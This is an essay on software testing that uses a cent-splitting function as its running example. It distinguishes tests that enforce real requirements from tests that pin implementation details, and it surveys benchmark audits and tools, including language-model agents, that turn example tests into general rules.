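In the unit-testing chapter of a book about its engineering practices, Google calls a test "brittle" if it fails after an unrelated change that introduces no real bug. Ideally, programmers should have to edit an existing test only when the requirements change, not when they reorganise the code, fix a bug or add a feature. This suggests an easy way to carry out step 2 on an old project, which is to search its history for tests that programmers had to edit after only reorganising the code.

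Google's main advice is to call the code the way its users do. One example is a class that transfers money between accounts and stores each transaction as text, such as "me,you,100". A brittle test calls the private storage method and checks for exactly that text. A better test sets two balances to 150 and 20, transfers 100 through the public method, and checks that the balances are 50 and 120. The team can then change the storage format without editing the test.

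"Public" here means available to people outside the team that owns the code, which may not match what the programming language marks as public. Google recommends testing a helper through the classes that use it if it serves only one or two, but testing a general-purpose library directly even if only its owners can use it. Google calls drawing this boundary "more art than science". `_rank_remainders` is an easy case because it serves only `split` and its name begins with an underscore.

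### Kinds of assertion

Some kinds of assertion enforce implementation details far more often than others, but no kind is always safe or always wrong. The table gives an example of each kind and the question that usually distinguishes a law from a detail.

| Kind of assertion | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Return value | `split(100, [1, 1])` gives `[50, 50]` | Is any other answer right? |
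| Relation between operations | `split(n, [2, 2])` equals `split(n, [1, 1])` | Does it follow from what the operations are for? |
| Error behaviour | an empty list raises a `ValueError` | Do callers need to recognise this error? |
| Ordering | the first person gets the odd cent | Did anyone promise this order? |
| Exact wording | the message is "no weights" | Does a person or program rely on these words? |
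| Snapshot | a payslip page matches a saved copy | Which parts of the page matter? |
| Call on a mock | `split` calls `_rank_remainders` once | Does the call itself affect anyone? |
| Private name | `_rank_remainders` exists | May outsiders use it? |
| Timing | `split` finishes within 5 milliseconds | Did anyone promise a limit? |

Testing for exact return values suits cases with only one right answer. In other cases, it can turn incidental behavior into a requirement. Henney's *Test for Required Behavior, Not Incidental Behavior* gives the example of `strcmp`, a C function that compares two pieces of text. It must return a negative number, zero or a positive number, depending on whether the first text sorts before, the same as or after the second. Many implementations use −1 and +1, and programmers write tests that check for exactly those values. When such a test fails on a correct program,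 a programmer who trusts the test may change the code to make it pass.

Loosening an assertion can let wrong code pass. *Test Precisely and Concretely* (Henney, 2021) shows that if a test checks only that a sorting function's output is in order and has the right length, it will accept a list of zeros. It will also accept a list filled with copies of the first element, an example Henney based on a real mistake in production code. The full rule is that the output contains the original elements in non-descending order, and an exact example can be a good test of that law. Henney prefers to test that sorting `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9]` gives `[1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 9]`, because no other answer is right and the code to check the general rule might be more complicated than the sorting function.

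Relations between public operations are usually the safest assertions, because they don't mention how any operation works. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, describe a method that builds whole specifications out of them. Their example is a container of whole numbers, which may include duplicates and has no order. The operation `isin(x, c)` reports whether `x` is in container `c`, `remove(x, c)` takes out one copy of `x`, and `x :: c` is the container after adding `x`. Six axioms define the behaviour of `isin` and `remove`. One of them amounts to the rule that adding a number and then removing it restores the original container:

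$$\mathrm{remove}(x,\; x :: c) = c.$$

A test is an axiom with specific values filled in.

Even a test of this law can be too strict if it compares the wrong things. Suppose an implementation stores the numbers in a list, newest first, and `remove` deletes the oldest copy. Adding 0 to a container stored as `[1, 0]` gives `[0, 1, 0]`, and removing 0 then leaves `[0, 1]`. A test that compares the stored lists fails, even though the container is unordered and holds the same numbers as before. Gaudel and Le Gall avoid this with "behavioural equality", which treats two containers as equal if every sequence of operations ending in a directly observable value, such as the true or false returned by `isin`, gives the same result for both.

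There are usually infinitely many such sequences, so a tester can only try some of them. None is redundant in general, because a faulty program could fail on that sequence alone. The same limit applies to $p \sim_I q$ above. A few experiments can show that two programs differ, but showing that they don't requires an argument about the code.

Snapshots are hard to classify as law or implementation detail because they compare everything at once. A saved copy of a payslip page contains the amounts as well as the spacing, wording and column order, so a failure could mean a wrong payment or a moved comma. Henney counts spacing and precise wording as incidental in most programs, with exceptions such as an XML generator that offers configurable formatting. T1 may be a very small snapshot.

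Checking calls on mocks has a further weakness, which Google's *Test Doubles*, another chapter of the same book, illustrates with sorting. A test replaces the quicksort routine with a mock and checks that the program called it. The test fails if a programmer switches to another sorting method, and it can't show that the numbers ended up in order, because the mock doesn't sort. Some Google engineers jokingly call such tests "change-detector tests". hannomalie worked on a service that used a language model to turn text into structured data, where colleagues insisted on mocking every call to the model. The tests only checked that the program called certain methods, so they didn't detect changes in the model. The service broke, and the team went back to slow manual testing until it wrote tests that used the real model.

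### The five tests of `split`

T1 contains three requirements, which separate assertions make visible:

```python
result = split(100, [1, 1, 1])
assert sum(result) == 100
assert sorted(result) == [33, 33, 34]
assert result[0] == 34
```

The first assertion reflects a law, because a function that pays out 99 or 101 cents has not divided a dollar. A contract that let the payer keep the odd cents would need a different function. *Structure & Behavior* (Beck, 2022) mentions a similar rule for payroll, that total entitlements must equal total deductions, as one way to describe behaviour besides input-output pairs. The sum check is too weak on its own, since `[100, 0, 0]` passes.

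The second assertion rules out that answer and accepts all three ways of placing the odd cent. It reflects the rule that each person's amount must differ from their exact share by less than a cent, which is a law if the payees are owed fairness to the nearest cent. The third assertion is a convention. Unless a contract requires it, a program that gives the odd cent to the last person is equally correct.

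The second and third assertions together accept exactly the same results as T1, so splitting it loses nothing. If the convention changes, only one line has to change. Beck's *Composable Tests* describes a similar saving for a program with four ways of computing interest and five ways of reporting it. Testing every combination takes 20 tests, while testing each part separately takes nine, plus one to check that the parts work together. A change to one report format then affects one or two tests instead of four.

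T2 and T3 reflect laws. The exact shares are whole cents, so every reasonable convention gives the same answer. But T1, T2 and T3 all depend on a minor implementation detail, which is that the function returns a list. Python treats the list `[50, 50]` and the tuple `(50, 50)` as unequal, so a version that returns a tuple would fail all three tests, even though it would work just as well for callers that only loop through the amounts.

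T4 combines a law with two choices. An empty list of payments can't add up to 100 cents, so the law about the sum leaves `split(100, [])` with no valid list to return, and some kind of error is the natural response. (This doesn't apply to `split(0, [])`, because an empty list adds up to 0.) The type of error is a choice that callers may need to know about, because code that catches a `ValueError` will miss a different exception. The wording "no weights" is a detail under the interface chosen above, but T4 still got credit in the previous section's mutation score for detecting that the message had disappeared.

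T5 enforces an implementation detail, and changing its expected value would not fix that. If T5 was written to catch `split` ranking people incorrectly, a test of `split(101, [2, 3, 3])` can check the ranking through the amounts returned. A team that knows of no other reason for T5 should delete it.

### When users depend on details

The procedure assumes that users rely only on what they are entitled to. In practice they also rely on other behavior, an observation known as Hyrum's law after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Google warns that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," whatever the contract promises.

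The standard example is a set that stores its items by hashing, which leaves them in no obvious order. Most programmers know not to rely on that order, but programs come to depend on it anyway. Changing it then takes a lot of work, even though a new order may defend against certain attacks or allow a faster algorithm. Some languages randomise the order to stop people relying on it. Google reports that some code now uses the randomised order as a crude source of random numbers, and that removing the randomness would break that code.

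A user of `split` might similarly have written a report that assumes the first of several equal payees receives the most. Moving the odd cent would break the report, although nobody promised to keep it there. Program A's own tie-break works only because Python's `sorted` leaves tied items in their original order, but that dependency is safe because the Python documentation guarantees the behaviour.

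Hyrum's law makes the distinction between laws and details less useful in practice, because changing a detail can harm users who rely on it. If a team treated everything that anyone relied on as part of the interface, the only correct alternative to a popular program might be a near-perfect copy. Google compares the problem to entropy, which engineers can plan for but not eliminate. Clear promises give the owners some freedom to change details, but they still have to weigh each change against what it would break. A test for a detail that a known user relies on is worth keeping if its name or a comment records that reason. Otherwise, someone inferring general rules from the suite will mistake the detail for a law.

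Hyrum's law concerns observable behaviour, so it could justify keeping the error message or the placement of the odd cent. But none of this justifies T5, because users of `split` normally can't observe which function did the sorting.

Sometimes, though, structure is part of the requirement. Google accepts tests that count calls if the number or order of calls matters, for example to confirm that a cache (a store of earlier results) prevents repeated database queries. It also prefers tests to check only calls that change something outside the code, such as sending an email. If `_rank_remainders` used an outside service that charged for each request, the number of requests would matter to whoever paid for them. The right test would then allow at most one request to the service, whereas T5 requires exactly one call to a particular helper and so rejects a free way of doing the same job.

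Timing can be a requirement too. A function that compares passwords may have to take equally long for right and wrong guesses, because a difference could help an attacker. In all these cases the criterion still works once the interface includes the relevant observation, whether a request, an email or a delay. But a test of speed has to measure the real implementation, because, as Google points out, a fake (a simplified working substitute) need not run at the same speed.

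### Over-strict tests in coding benchmarks

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gives some idea of how often tests from real projects enforce implementation details. The audit covered 138 problems, each of which the o3 model had attempted 64 times. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found that 35.5% of the problems had over-strict tests, 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults, for a total of 59.4%.

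The `get_annotation` case belongs to the first group. The task was to make pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of Python classes, show the types programmers had written in their code. Two programs could draw identical diagrams and get different verdicts because only one had a function named `get_annotation`, so these tests fail the criterion in the same way as T5.

OpenAI's example of the second group comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the task description, the function missed the answer 0 when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. But the original developer had fixed two other issues in the same change, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

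Those tests could all reflect laws, because they check the results of a public function and a mathematician could confirm the right answers without looking at the code. The problem was that nobody had given the model the full task. OpenAI later renamed this category accordingly, from "wide" tests to "underspecified prompts".

A third example, from the web framework Django, falls between the two. The tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. Parameter names are part of the interface because callers must type them, but a newcomer to the project could not have guessed this one. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. A model can therefore meet an unstated requirement because it has already seen the answer.

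These percentages overstate the rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed. If none of the other 362 problems had a fault, the overall rate would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%. The same selection probably missed many weak tests, since a weak test makes a problem easier to pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed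 each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

This figure is closer to a rate for the whole benchmark, because the filter covered every task. It could still be too low, since nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. It also covers more than over-strict tests, because "broken" includes underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%, so even careful reviewers can disagree about what is wrong with a test.

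OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI, some tests are over-strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and never meant them as a standard for every possible solution. The developer who imported `get_annotation` knew the function existed because they had just written it.

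## Turning example tests into general rules

Deleting T5 and separating the three requirements in T1 improves the suite for `split`, but the remaining tests cover only four inputs. A rule such as "the amounts add up to the total" covers every input, and, as with the four-bit functions, no set of examples logically implies such a rule. Generalising from tests therefore requires additional information, and each source of it introduces its own kind of mistake. These sources include an understanding of the job, a list of likely rules, the program's code, and a language model's background knowledge.

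### By hand

In test-driven development, the general rule ends up in the code and the tests remain examples. Suppose nobody has written `split` yet and T2 is the only test. The line `return [50, 50]` passes it. T1 then fails, and the programmer can either add a special case for three people or look for a calculation that gives both answers. This one works:

```python
n = len(weights)
return [total_cents // n + (i < total_cents % n) for i in range(n)]
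```

Everyone gets the same whole number of cents, and the first people in the list each get one of the leftover cents. Programmers call this use of a second example triangulation, after the surveyor's method of fixing a position from two known points. The new code also passes T3, although it doesn't use the sizes of the weights. To pass a fourth example, that `split(100, [1, 3])` must return `[25, 75]`, the programmer has to use the weights.

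Martin (2017) makes a general claim in *Test Contra-variance*: "As the tests get more specific, the production code gets more generic." Martin accepts that no test suite can specify every required behaviour. As the examples accumulate, a good designer will generalise instead of writing code for each one, and the process ends when nobody can write another failing test.

That is a fair description of how a skilled programmer works, but the tests don't make the code general. A chain of `if` statements with one branch per example would also pass at every step. Writing the next failing test also requires knowing the right answer for an input nobody has tried. Programs A and B both pass after the fourth example, so the process stops there unless somebody thinks to test 101 cents.

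A parameterised test goes a little further by separating the procedure from the values. T1 to T3 could become a single test that takes a total, a list of weights and an expected result from each row of a three-row table. This saves typing, but the test still checks only three examples.

The expected result is the hard part of a test to generalise. *Generating Tests by Example*, by Peleg, Rasin and Yahav, starts from a test that joins the texts "abc" and "bcd" and checks that the result has length 6. If both texts become parameters and the 6 stays, the test fails for most inputs. Adding a precondition that the two lengths add up to 6 makes the test correct, but limits it to those inputs. Replacing the 6 with the sum of the two lengths gives a rule for all texts, but the programmer has to know why the answer was 6.

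### Property-based testing

Property-based testing checks a stated rule on many generated inputs. It began with QuickCheck, a Haskell library that Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000. The best-known Python version is Hypothesis, which came out in early 2015, according to its author's article *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019).

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind such a test as

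$$\forall x \in X: \; pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)),$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $pre$ is the precondition, $f$ is the program and $P$ is the rule, or property. A generator draws inputs that meet the precondition, and an oracle checks $P$ on each input and its output. For `split`, a test might look like this:

```python
@given(total=st.integers(0, 1000),
       weights=st.lists(st.integers(1, 9), min_size=1))
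def test_fair_split(total, weights):
    shares = split(total, weights)
    assert len(shares) == len(weights)
    assert sum(shares) == total
    for share, w in zip(shares, weights):
        assert abs(share * sum(weights) - total * w) < sum(weights)
```

The last line checks that each amount is less than one cent from the exact share, with both sides of the inequality multiplied by the sum of the weights to avoid fractions. Nobody has to work out an expected result, which removes the main obstacle to random testing.

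Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. When one fails, the library shrinks it by searching for a smaller input that still fails. For program B, it would probably arrive at `split(2, [1, 1, 1])`, where B gives both cents to the first person.

A pass is still only evidence that the code follows the rule. If a fault affects 1% of the generated inputs and the draws are independent, 100 draws will miss it 37% of the time. Writing the generator also involves decisions about the specification. The weights above start at 1 because program A divides by their sum, so `split(100, [0, 0])` crashes. That crash could be a bug, or the input could be outside the precondition, and T1 to T4 do not determine which. Whoever wrote `st.integers(1, 9)` treated the input as outside the precondition, perhaps without noticing.

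Most properties in practice take one of a few forms:

| Form | General example | For `split` |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantity | sorting a list keeps the same elements | the amounts add up to the total |
| Round trip | decoding an encoded message restores it | none, because different weights can give the same amounts |
| Agreement with a simpler program | a fast routine matches a slow one | `split` matches a program that tries every division and keeps the one closest to the exact shares |
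| Metamorphic relation (a link between two runs) | $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$ | doubling every weight changes nothing |

These rules differ a lot in strength. Programs B, C and D and the version that ignores its weights all pass the sum rule and the doubling rule, but all four break the one-cent rule. Program D, which favours the largest weights, had passed every example test, but for `split(10, [2, 1, 1])` it gives the first person 6 cents instead of exactly 5. Cases like this are common with small weights and rare with large ones, so a generator that draws weights from a modest range is more likely to find them.

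The simpler program in the table is the strongest check, because it determines the whole result once someone adds a rule for ties. But it is slow. There are about 100 million ways to divide 101 cents among six people, so the program would be practical only for small totals and few people.

Plausible relations can also be false. One example is that reversing the list of weights reverses the amounts. Program A breaks this relation on T1's input because it gives the odd cent to whoever comes first.

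Few projects use property-based tests. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 222 of 180,000 packages in Python's public package index listed the testing library Hypothesis as a dependency. Developers told researchers they struggled to write generators and think of rules worth checking.

### From observed runs

Researchers have tried to automate the search for rules since the 1990s. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, infer rules from the values that a program's variables take while it runs. Their tool is called Daikon, and the rules are invariants, meaning properties that hold at a certain point in a program, such as the moment a function returns. It works like this:

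1. Add code that records the values of variables at the chosen points.
2. Run the program, typically on its test suite.
3. Fill in a fixed list of templates with those variables. Examples in Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, include $x = a$, $x \neq 0$, $a \le x \le b$ and linear relationships between variables.
4. Discard every candidate that any recorded value contradicts.
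5. Report the rest, provided that enough values have tested them.

The same procedure works by hand on T1 to T3. Here are eight candidates for `split`, with a column for the fourth example:

| Candidate | T1 | T2 | T3 | `split(100, [1, 3])` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 100 | holds | holds | fails | |
| Every amount is above zero | holds | holds | fails | |
| All amounts are equal | fails | | | |
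| The amounts add up to the total | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| There is one amount per weight | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Each amount is within one cent of the exact share | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| The first amount is the largest, or ties for it | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| The amounts differ by at most one cent | holds | holds | holds | fails |

Five candidate rules survive T1 to T3, and two of them are false. Only T1 supports "the first amount is the largest", because T2 and T3 return equal amounts. That evidence is weak, since an odd cent placed at random would go to the first of three people a third of the time. "The amounts differ by at most one cent" survived because T1 and T2 use equal weights and T3 has no money to divide.

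The result `[25, 75]` removes both. The order of the weights matters, because the more obvious test, that `split(100, [3, 1])` gives `[75, 25]`, would have removed only the last candidate. Ernst and colleagues warned in 1999 that the accuracy of the inferred invariants depends on the quality and completeness of the tests.

A discarded candidate may also be a rule that would be true with an added condition. The amounts of people with equal weights do differ by at most one cent, which follows from the one-cent rule. A detector can find this narrower rule only if its templates allow conditions. Speculate, a tool by Braquehais (2017) for Haskell programs, searches for conditional equations and inequalities among a given set of functions, treating each as a black box.

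More runs can only remove candidate rules, not add ones that the templates leave out. The one-cent rule is in the table only because someone thought to compare each amount with an exact share. A template list therefore has the same role as Bernot's hypotheses about the program, since it limits the set of generalisations that the tests then narrow down.

The runs come from the existing program, so a bug can also make the detector drop a true rule. If the recorded runs came from program B and included `split(101, [1, 1, 1])`, the result `[35, 33, 33]` would contradict the one-cent rule, and the detector would drop that rule. In a longer article with the same title as the 1999 paper, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) report that Daikon rediscovered the invariants in a set of textbook programs. Those programs were formally derived, so they were unusually likely to be correct. Ernst and colleagues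 claim accuracy "at least for small programs".

### From the tests' own structure

JARVIS, a tool by Peleg and colleagues, applies templates to the tests themselves. It first groups tests that make the same calls and replaces their constants with parameters. It then looks for a rule that fits each group, draws new values that satisfy the rule, and runs the code on them.

One example is an `Interval` class from the Apache Commons Math library. Four test assertions check the midpoint $z$ of an interval from $x$ to $y$. Three give correct midpoints: 4.0 for the interval from 2.3 to 5.7, 1.0 for 1 to 1, and 2.5 for 2 to 3. The fourth requires that the midpoint of 2 to 2 is *not* 2.1. A general rule for $z$ must accept the three positive examples and reject the negative one.

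The template $z = ax + by$ works with $a = b = \tfrac12$. The template $z \ge |ax - by|$ fails for every choice of $a$ and $b$, because the interval from 1 to 1 requires $|a - b| \le 1$ while rejecting 2.1 requires $|a - b| > 1.05$. But $z \le |ax - by|$ also works, with $a = \tfrac25$ and $b = -\tfrac35$, so two rules fit the examples. JARVIS ranks them and picks the equation, which is correct, but the four assertions don't prove that the ranking is right.

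The negative example matters a lot in this case, but most test suites contain few negative examples, and T1 to T3 have none. Real tests also include deliberate oddities, such as passing a whole number where the code expects a decimal, and JARVIS keeps them by drawing some of its new values the same way.

The results were useful but uneven. Value coverage, which measures how widely the tests vary their arguments, rose from 8 to 102 for a comparison of decimal numbers, but fell from 2,001 to 65 for a number-conversion test that had already used widely varied arguments.

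In the same class, an inferred rule makes a bug visible but doesn't flag it. From two tests of an interval's size, JARVIS infers that the size is the upper bound minus the lower bound. In half of all possible pairs, the "lower" bound is the larger number, so the size comes out negative. This was a real bug in the library, and no test covered such a pair. The rule and the code give the same negative answer, so a person still has to notice that an interval can't have a negative size.

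### From the program's code

Teralizer, a tool for Java, takes the general rule from the code that a test runs. In Glock, Bauer and Pinzger (2025), in *Teralizer*, the running example is a function that calculates a bonus from an employee's sales and sales target:

- if half the sales reach the target, the bonus is a tenth of the sales;
- otherwise, if the sales reach the target, it is a twentieth;
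- otherwise it is zero.

One assertion requires a bonus of 75 for sales of 1,500 and a target of 1,000. Teralizer runs this test while treating the two inputs as symbols, and records every condition that decides which way the code goes. The run ends with a path condition, which describes all the inputs that would follow the same route, and a formula for the output:

$$\frac{sales}{2} < target \;\text{ and }\; sales \ge target \quad\Rightarrow\quad bonus = \frac{sales}{20}.$$

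Teralizer then replaces the 75 with the formula and generates other inputs that meet the condition. The new test checks the bonus for inputs across the whole route instead of for just one. This catches mistakes at the boundaries, where a change from `>=` to `>` affects a single value that the original test probably missed.

Glock and colleagues measured the benefit by mutation score. On EqBench, a benchmark of small numerical programs, automatically generated suites started at about 48 to 52% and gained 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. For utility classes from Apache Commons, generated suites gained 0.8 to 1.3 points. The developers' own tests for the same classes gained only 0.05 to 0.07 points.

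Glock and colleagues give two reasons for that last figure. The developers' suite already caught 80.35% of the mutants, which left fewer to find. The Apache functions also put complicated conditions on their inputs, so random generation often fails to find values that satisfy them. The second reason helps explain the difference between EqBench and Apache Commons, but not the difference between the two kinds of Apache suite. Both kinds test the same functions, so that difference must come from the tests, including how many the tool can process.

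A generalised test also follows the same route through the code as the original and checks the same result. It can catch mutants that a different number would expose, but not those that can only be caught with a new route or a new assertion. Before generalisation, the generated suites caught only 28% of the mutants that shifted a boundary, and Teralizer improved on this. They caught 25% of the mutants that deleted a call with no return value, but Teralizer barely helped with these because detecting the deletion usually takes a new assertion. If developers had already picked boundary values by hand, most of the mutants their tests missed would be ones that new numbers cannot catch.

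The tool also has trouble with ordinary code. It handles numbers, true-or-false values and text, but not lists, so it can't handle `split`. *Teralizer* (Glock, Bauer and Pinzger, 2026), a later paper on the tool, reports that 85 of 584 open-source projects (14.6%) completed the whole process, up from 1.7% in the first study. Only 3.8% of the assertions in those projects reached the step that writes new tests.

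Better engineering could fix much of that, but not the dependence on the code. T1 shows why, if someone does the analysis by hand with the weights fixed at `[1, 1, 1]` and the total replaced by a symbol $n$. In program A, the loop that hands out leftover cents runs once, because 100 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The rule is

$$n \bmod 3 = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{result} = \left[\lfloor n/3 \rfloor + 1,\; \lfloor n/3 \rfloor,\; \lfloor n/3 \rfloor\right].$$

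Program B has no such loop, only the line `shares[0] += leftover`, so its route doesn't depend on the remainder. The same test now gives a rule for every total:

$$\text{result} = \left[\lfloor n/3 \rfloor + (n \bmod 3),\; \lfloor n/3 \rfloor,\; \lfloor n/3 \rfloor\right].$$

At 101 cents this requires `[35, 33, 33]`. A person may have carefully checked the `[34, 33, 33]` in T1, but that check covers only one total, and B's code supplied the answers for all the others. If someone later corrected B, the generalised test would wrongly fail.

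Glock and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their generalised tests detect changes in later versions of a program, but not faults that were already there. Teralizer discards any generalised test that fails on the current version, which makes sense for a tool that looks for unintended changes. As a result, its rules describe what the program does, including any behaviour nobody intended.

### With language models

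Language models can read documentation, names and comments, which templates and symbolic analysis ignore. Vikram and colleagues gave three models the documentation of 40 Python library functions and asked for property-based tests. In the best approach, GPT-4 first listed properties and then wrote a test for each, producing 733 test functions. Of these, 41.74% ran without errors and never failed on the real library. The researchers counted any failure against the test because they assumed a bad rule was more likely than a bug in the library.

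Passing tests can still be weak, so the researchers also altered each function's output to break a documented property and checked whether a test failed. By this measure, GPT-4's tests covered 20.5% of 200 documented properties.

Many of the false rules were nearly true. One test required the running totals of a table to have the same shape as the table, but the documentation guarantees this only under certain conditions. Another required a graph without cycles to have fewer edges than nodes, which is always true only for undirected graphs. The test also generated directed graphs, and the documentation never mentioned the rule. GPT-4 had apparently recalled the mathematical rule without its condition.

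Those models are now old, and later systems also run their tests and reconsider the failures. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that reads a Python module, proposes properties, tests them with Hypothesis and decides whether each failure is a bug or a bad test. On 100 popular packages, it produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had scored highest and judged 56% of those 50 valid.

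Some of the successful rules were simple. One was that NumPy's generator for a certain probability distribution should never return a negative number, but it sometimes did. Another was that when a function in a cloud-computing package split a dictionary into pieces, those pieces should combine to form the original, but the function returned the first piece repeatedly.

An equally simple rule, that Easter falls on a Sunday, failed on the package `dateutil`. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended, because it can calculate Easter in the Julian calendar, but agreed that this was confusing. The agent had wrongly assumed that the function would always return a Sunday.

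Reviewing an agent's bug reports can't reveal the bugs it missed, so *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, grouped into 100 problems. Each bug broke a documented rule, rarely showed up on generic random inputs, and left the library's own tests passing. The agents could read the documentation, the faulty code and the existing tests. An agent got credit for a bug if one of its test functions failed with the bug in place and passed after the benchmark removed only that bug.

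Eight models attempted every problem three times with each of two prompts. The first prompt was open-ended and asked for a failing test. The second described common types of property and asked for Hypothesis tests that covered the documented rules. With the second prompt, the models found between 42.1% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. Jing and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.8, which found 81.2%.

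With the open-ended prompt, Opus 4.8 found only 39.3% of the bugs, mainly because it stopped once it had exposed one. It wrote a median of two test functions per problem, compared with eight for Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all of its improvement came from telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. Adding a description of property types and a template raised its result by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for Qwen 3.6 Plus and about 11 for DeepSeek V3.2. Opus 4.8, the strongest model, evidently knew the usual forms of property already and only had to be thorough. Asking for properties lowered the share of bugs that Grok 4.1 Fast found by 8 points.

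The two prompts also led to different mistakes. In a sample of failures under the open-ended prompt, 59% of the tests had a wrong expected value, and 32% tried a few inputs that missed the bug. A general rule doesn't require calculating expected values, but the generator has to produce inputs that trigger the bug. With the property prompt, 31% of the sampled failures came from ranges that left out those inputs, and another 31% came from filters that removed them. For `split`, an agent might wrongly require every amount to equal the exact share, see the test fail, and add a filter that keeps only totals that divide evenly. The test would then pass on program A, and on B, C and D as well.

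Jing and colleagues chose bugs that property-based tests could catch, so the percentages don't apply to bugs in general. Naziri and colleagues ran Maaz and colleagues' agent on ten real programs, including databases and compilers, using the newer Claude Opus 5. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 as new bugs and rejected three. Most of the others were duplicates or still unanswered. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or hangs. The rest concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a rule for what counts as correct.

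The reports were much more reliable than the failing checks behind them. In a separate sample of 30 failing checks, 9 revealed real faults, so agents and people had to discard many bad rules.

Naziri and colleagues also traced where the rules came from in a sample of 500 tests. The rule came from documentation in 78% of cases, code in 14%, and general knowledge in 0.9%. The projects' own tests accounted for at most about 3%, a figure that also includes other sources such as published standards.

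The figure for general knowledge partly reflects the agent's instructions, which forbid it to test properties it merely thinks are true. Two models assigned the labels, and they agreed on the source only 75% of the time. Still, the low figure for tests suggests that a model may not turn a test suite into rules. When the agent had documentation, it mostly drew its rules from that instead. On a project where the tests are the only record of intent, it would have to rely more on the code and its own background knowledge.

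### Comparing the sources

The table compares how each source of generality would handle `split(101, [1, 1, 1])`, given T1 to T3 and the fourth example.

| Source | Rule | Results allowed for 101 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | the amounts add up, and each is within one cent of the exact share | `[34, 34, 33]`, `[34, 33, 34]`, `[33, 34, 34]` |
| Program A's code, on T1's route | a formula for totals that leave a remainder of 1 | no verdict, because 101 leaves 2 |
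| Program B's code, on T1's route | a formula for every total | `[35, 33, 33]` |
| Background knowledge | probably a standard way of rounding shares | depends on which method the model recalls |

Templates suit this function well only because the list happened to include the right comparison. The code gives the most precise rules, but they are only as good as the code, so they are much more valuable for a program that has paid people correctly for ten years than for one that an agent wrote this morning. Background knowledge is the only source in the table that could suggest a rule missing from both the tests and the code, but it is also the most likely to bring in a rule from a different problem. For example, a model might suggest several respectable rounding methods used to allocate parliamentary seats, but the payees' contract may not specify any of them.

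It helps to use more than one source because they fail in different ways. The formula from program B and the one-cent rule both fit all four examples but contradict each other at 101 cents. A tool can find that conflict without knowing which rule is right, then put one short question to someone who knows what the payees were promised.

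## Checking that an inferred rule is the intended one

The formula from program B and the one-cent rule conflict only because they come from different sources. Suppose an agent wrote B and then recorded its outputs as tests, including one that requires `[35, 33, 33]` for `split(101, [1, 1, 1])`. The rule "the first person gets every leftover cent" would then fit the code and all of those tests. More tests recorded from B would also fit the rule, but they wouldn't show that the rule is the intended one, because the code and the tests share a mistake.

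A better check tries the rule on several programs, some correct and some not. Let $\mathrm{Sat}(r)$ be the set of programs that obey rule $r$ on every input. The rules $r_1, \dots, r_k$ capture the specification if

$$\mathrm{Sat}(r_1) \cap \dots \cap \mathrm{Sat}(r_k) = \mathrm{Correct}(R).$$

Each rule has to accept all correct programs, and the rules together have to reject all incorrect ones. A rule that meets the first requirement is called a law. Nobody can try every program, so in practice the check uses a sample of programs.

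### Trying rules on several versions of `split`

Program E works like A, except that its `_rank_remainders` breaks ties in favour of later payees, so it divides a dollar among three equal payees as `[33, 33, 34]`. If the contract requires only fairness to the nearest cent, E is as correct as A. The table shows the results of checking three correct programs and two incorrect ones against four rules.

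| Rule | A (correct) | A with the sorting inside `split` (correct) | E (correct) | B (incorrect) | Ignores weights (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amounts add up to the total | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Each amount is within one cent of the exact share | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| With equal weights and one odd cent, the first person gets it | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
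| `split` calls `_rank_remainders` once | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |

The one-cent rule classifies all five programs correctly, provided they are run on suitable inputs. The rule about the total is also a law, but it catches neither incorrect program, so it has to be used with the one-cent rule. The rule about the odd cent accepts both incorrect programs and rejects a correct one.

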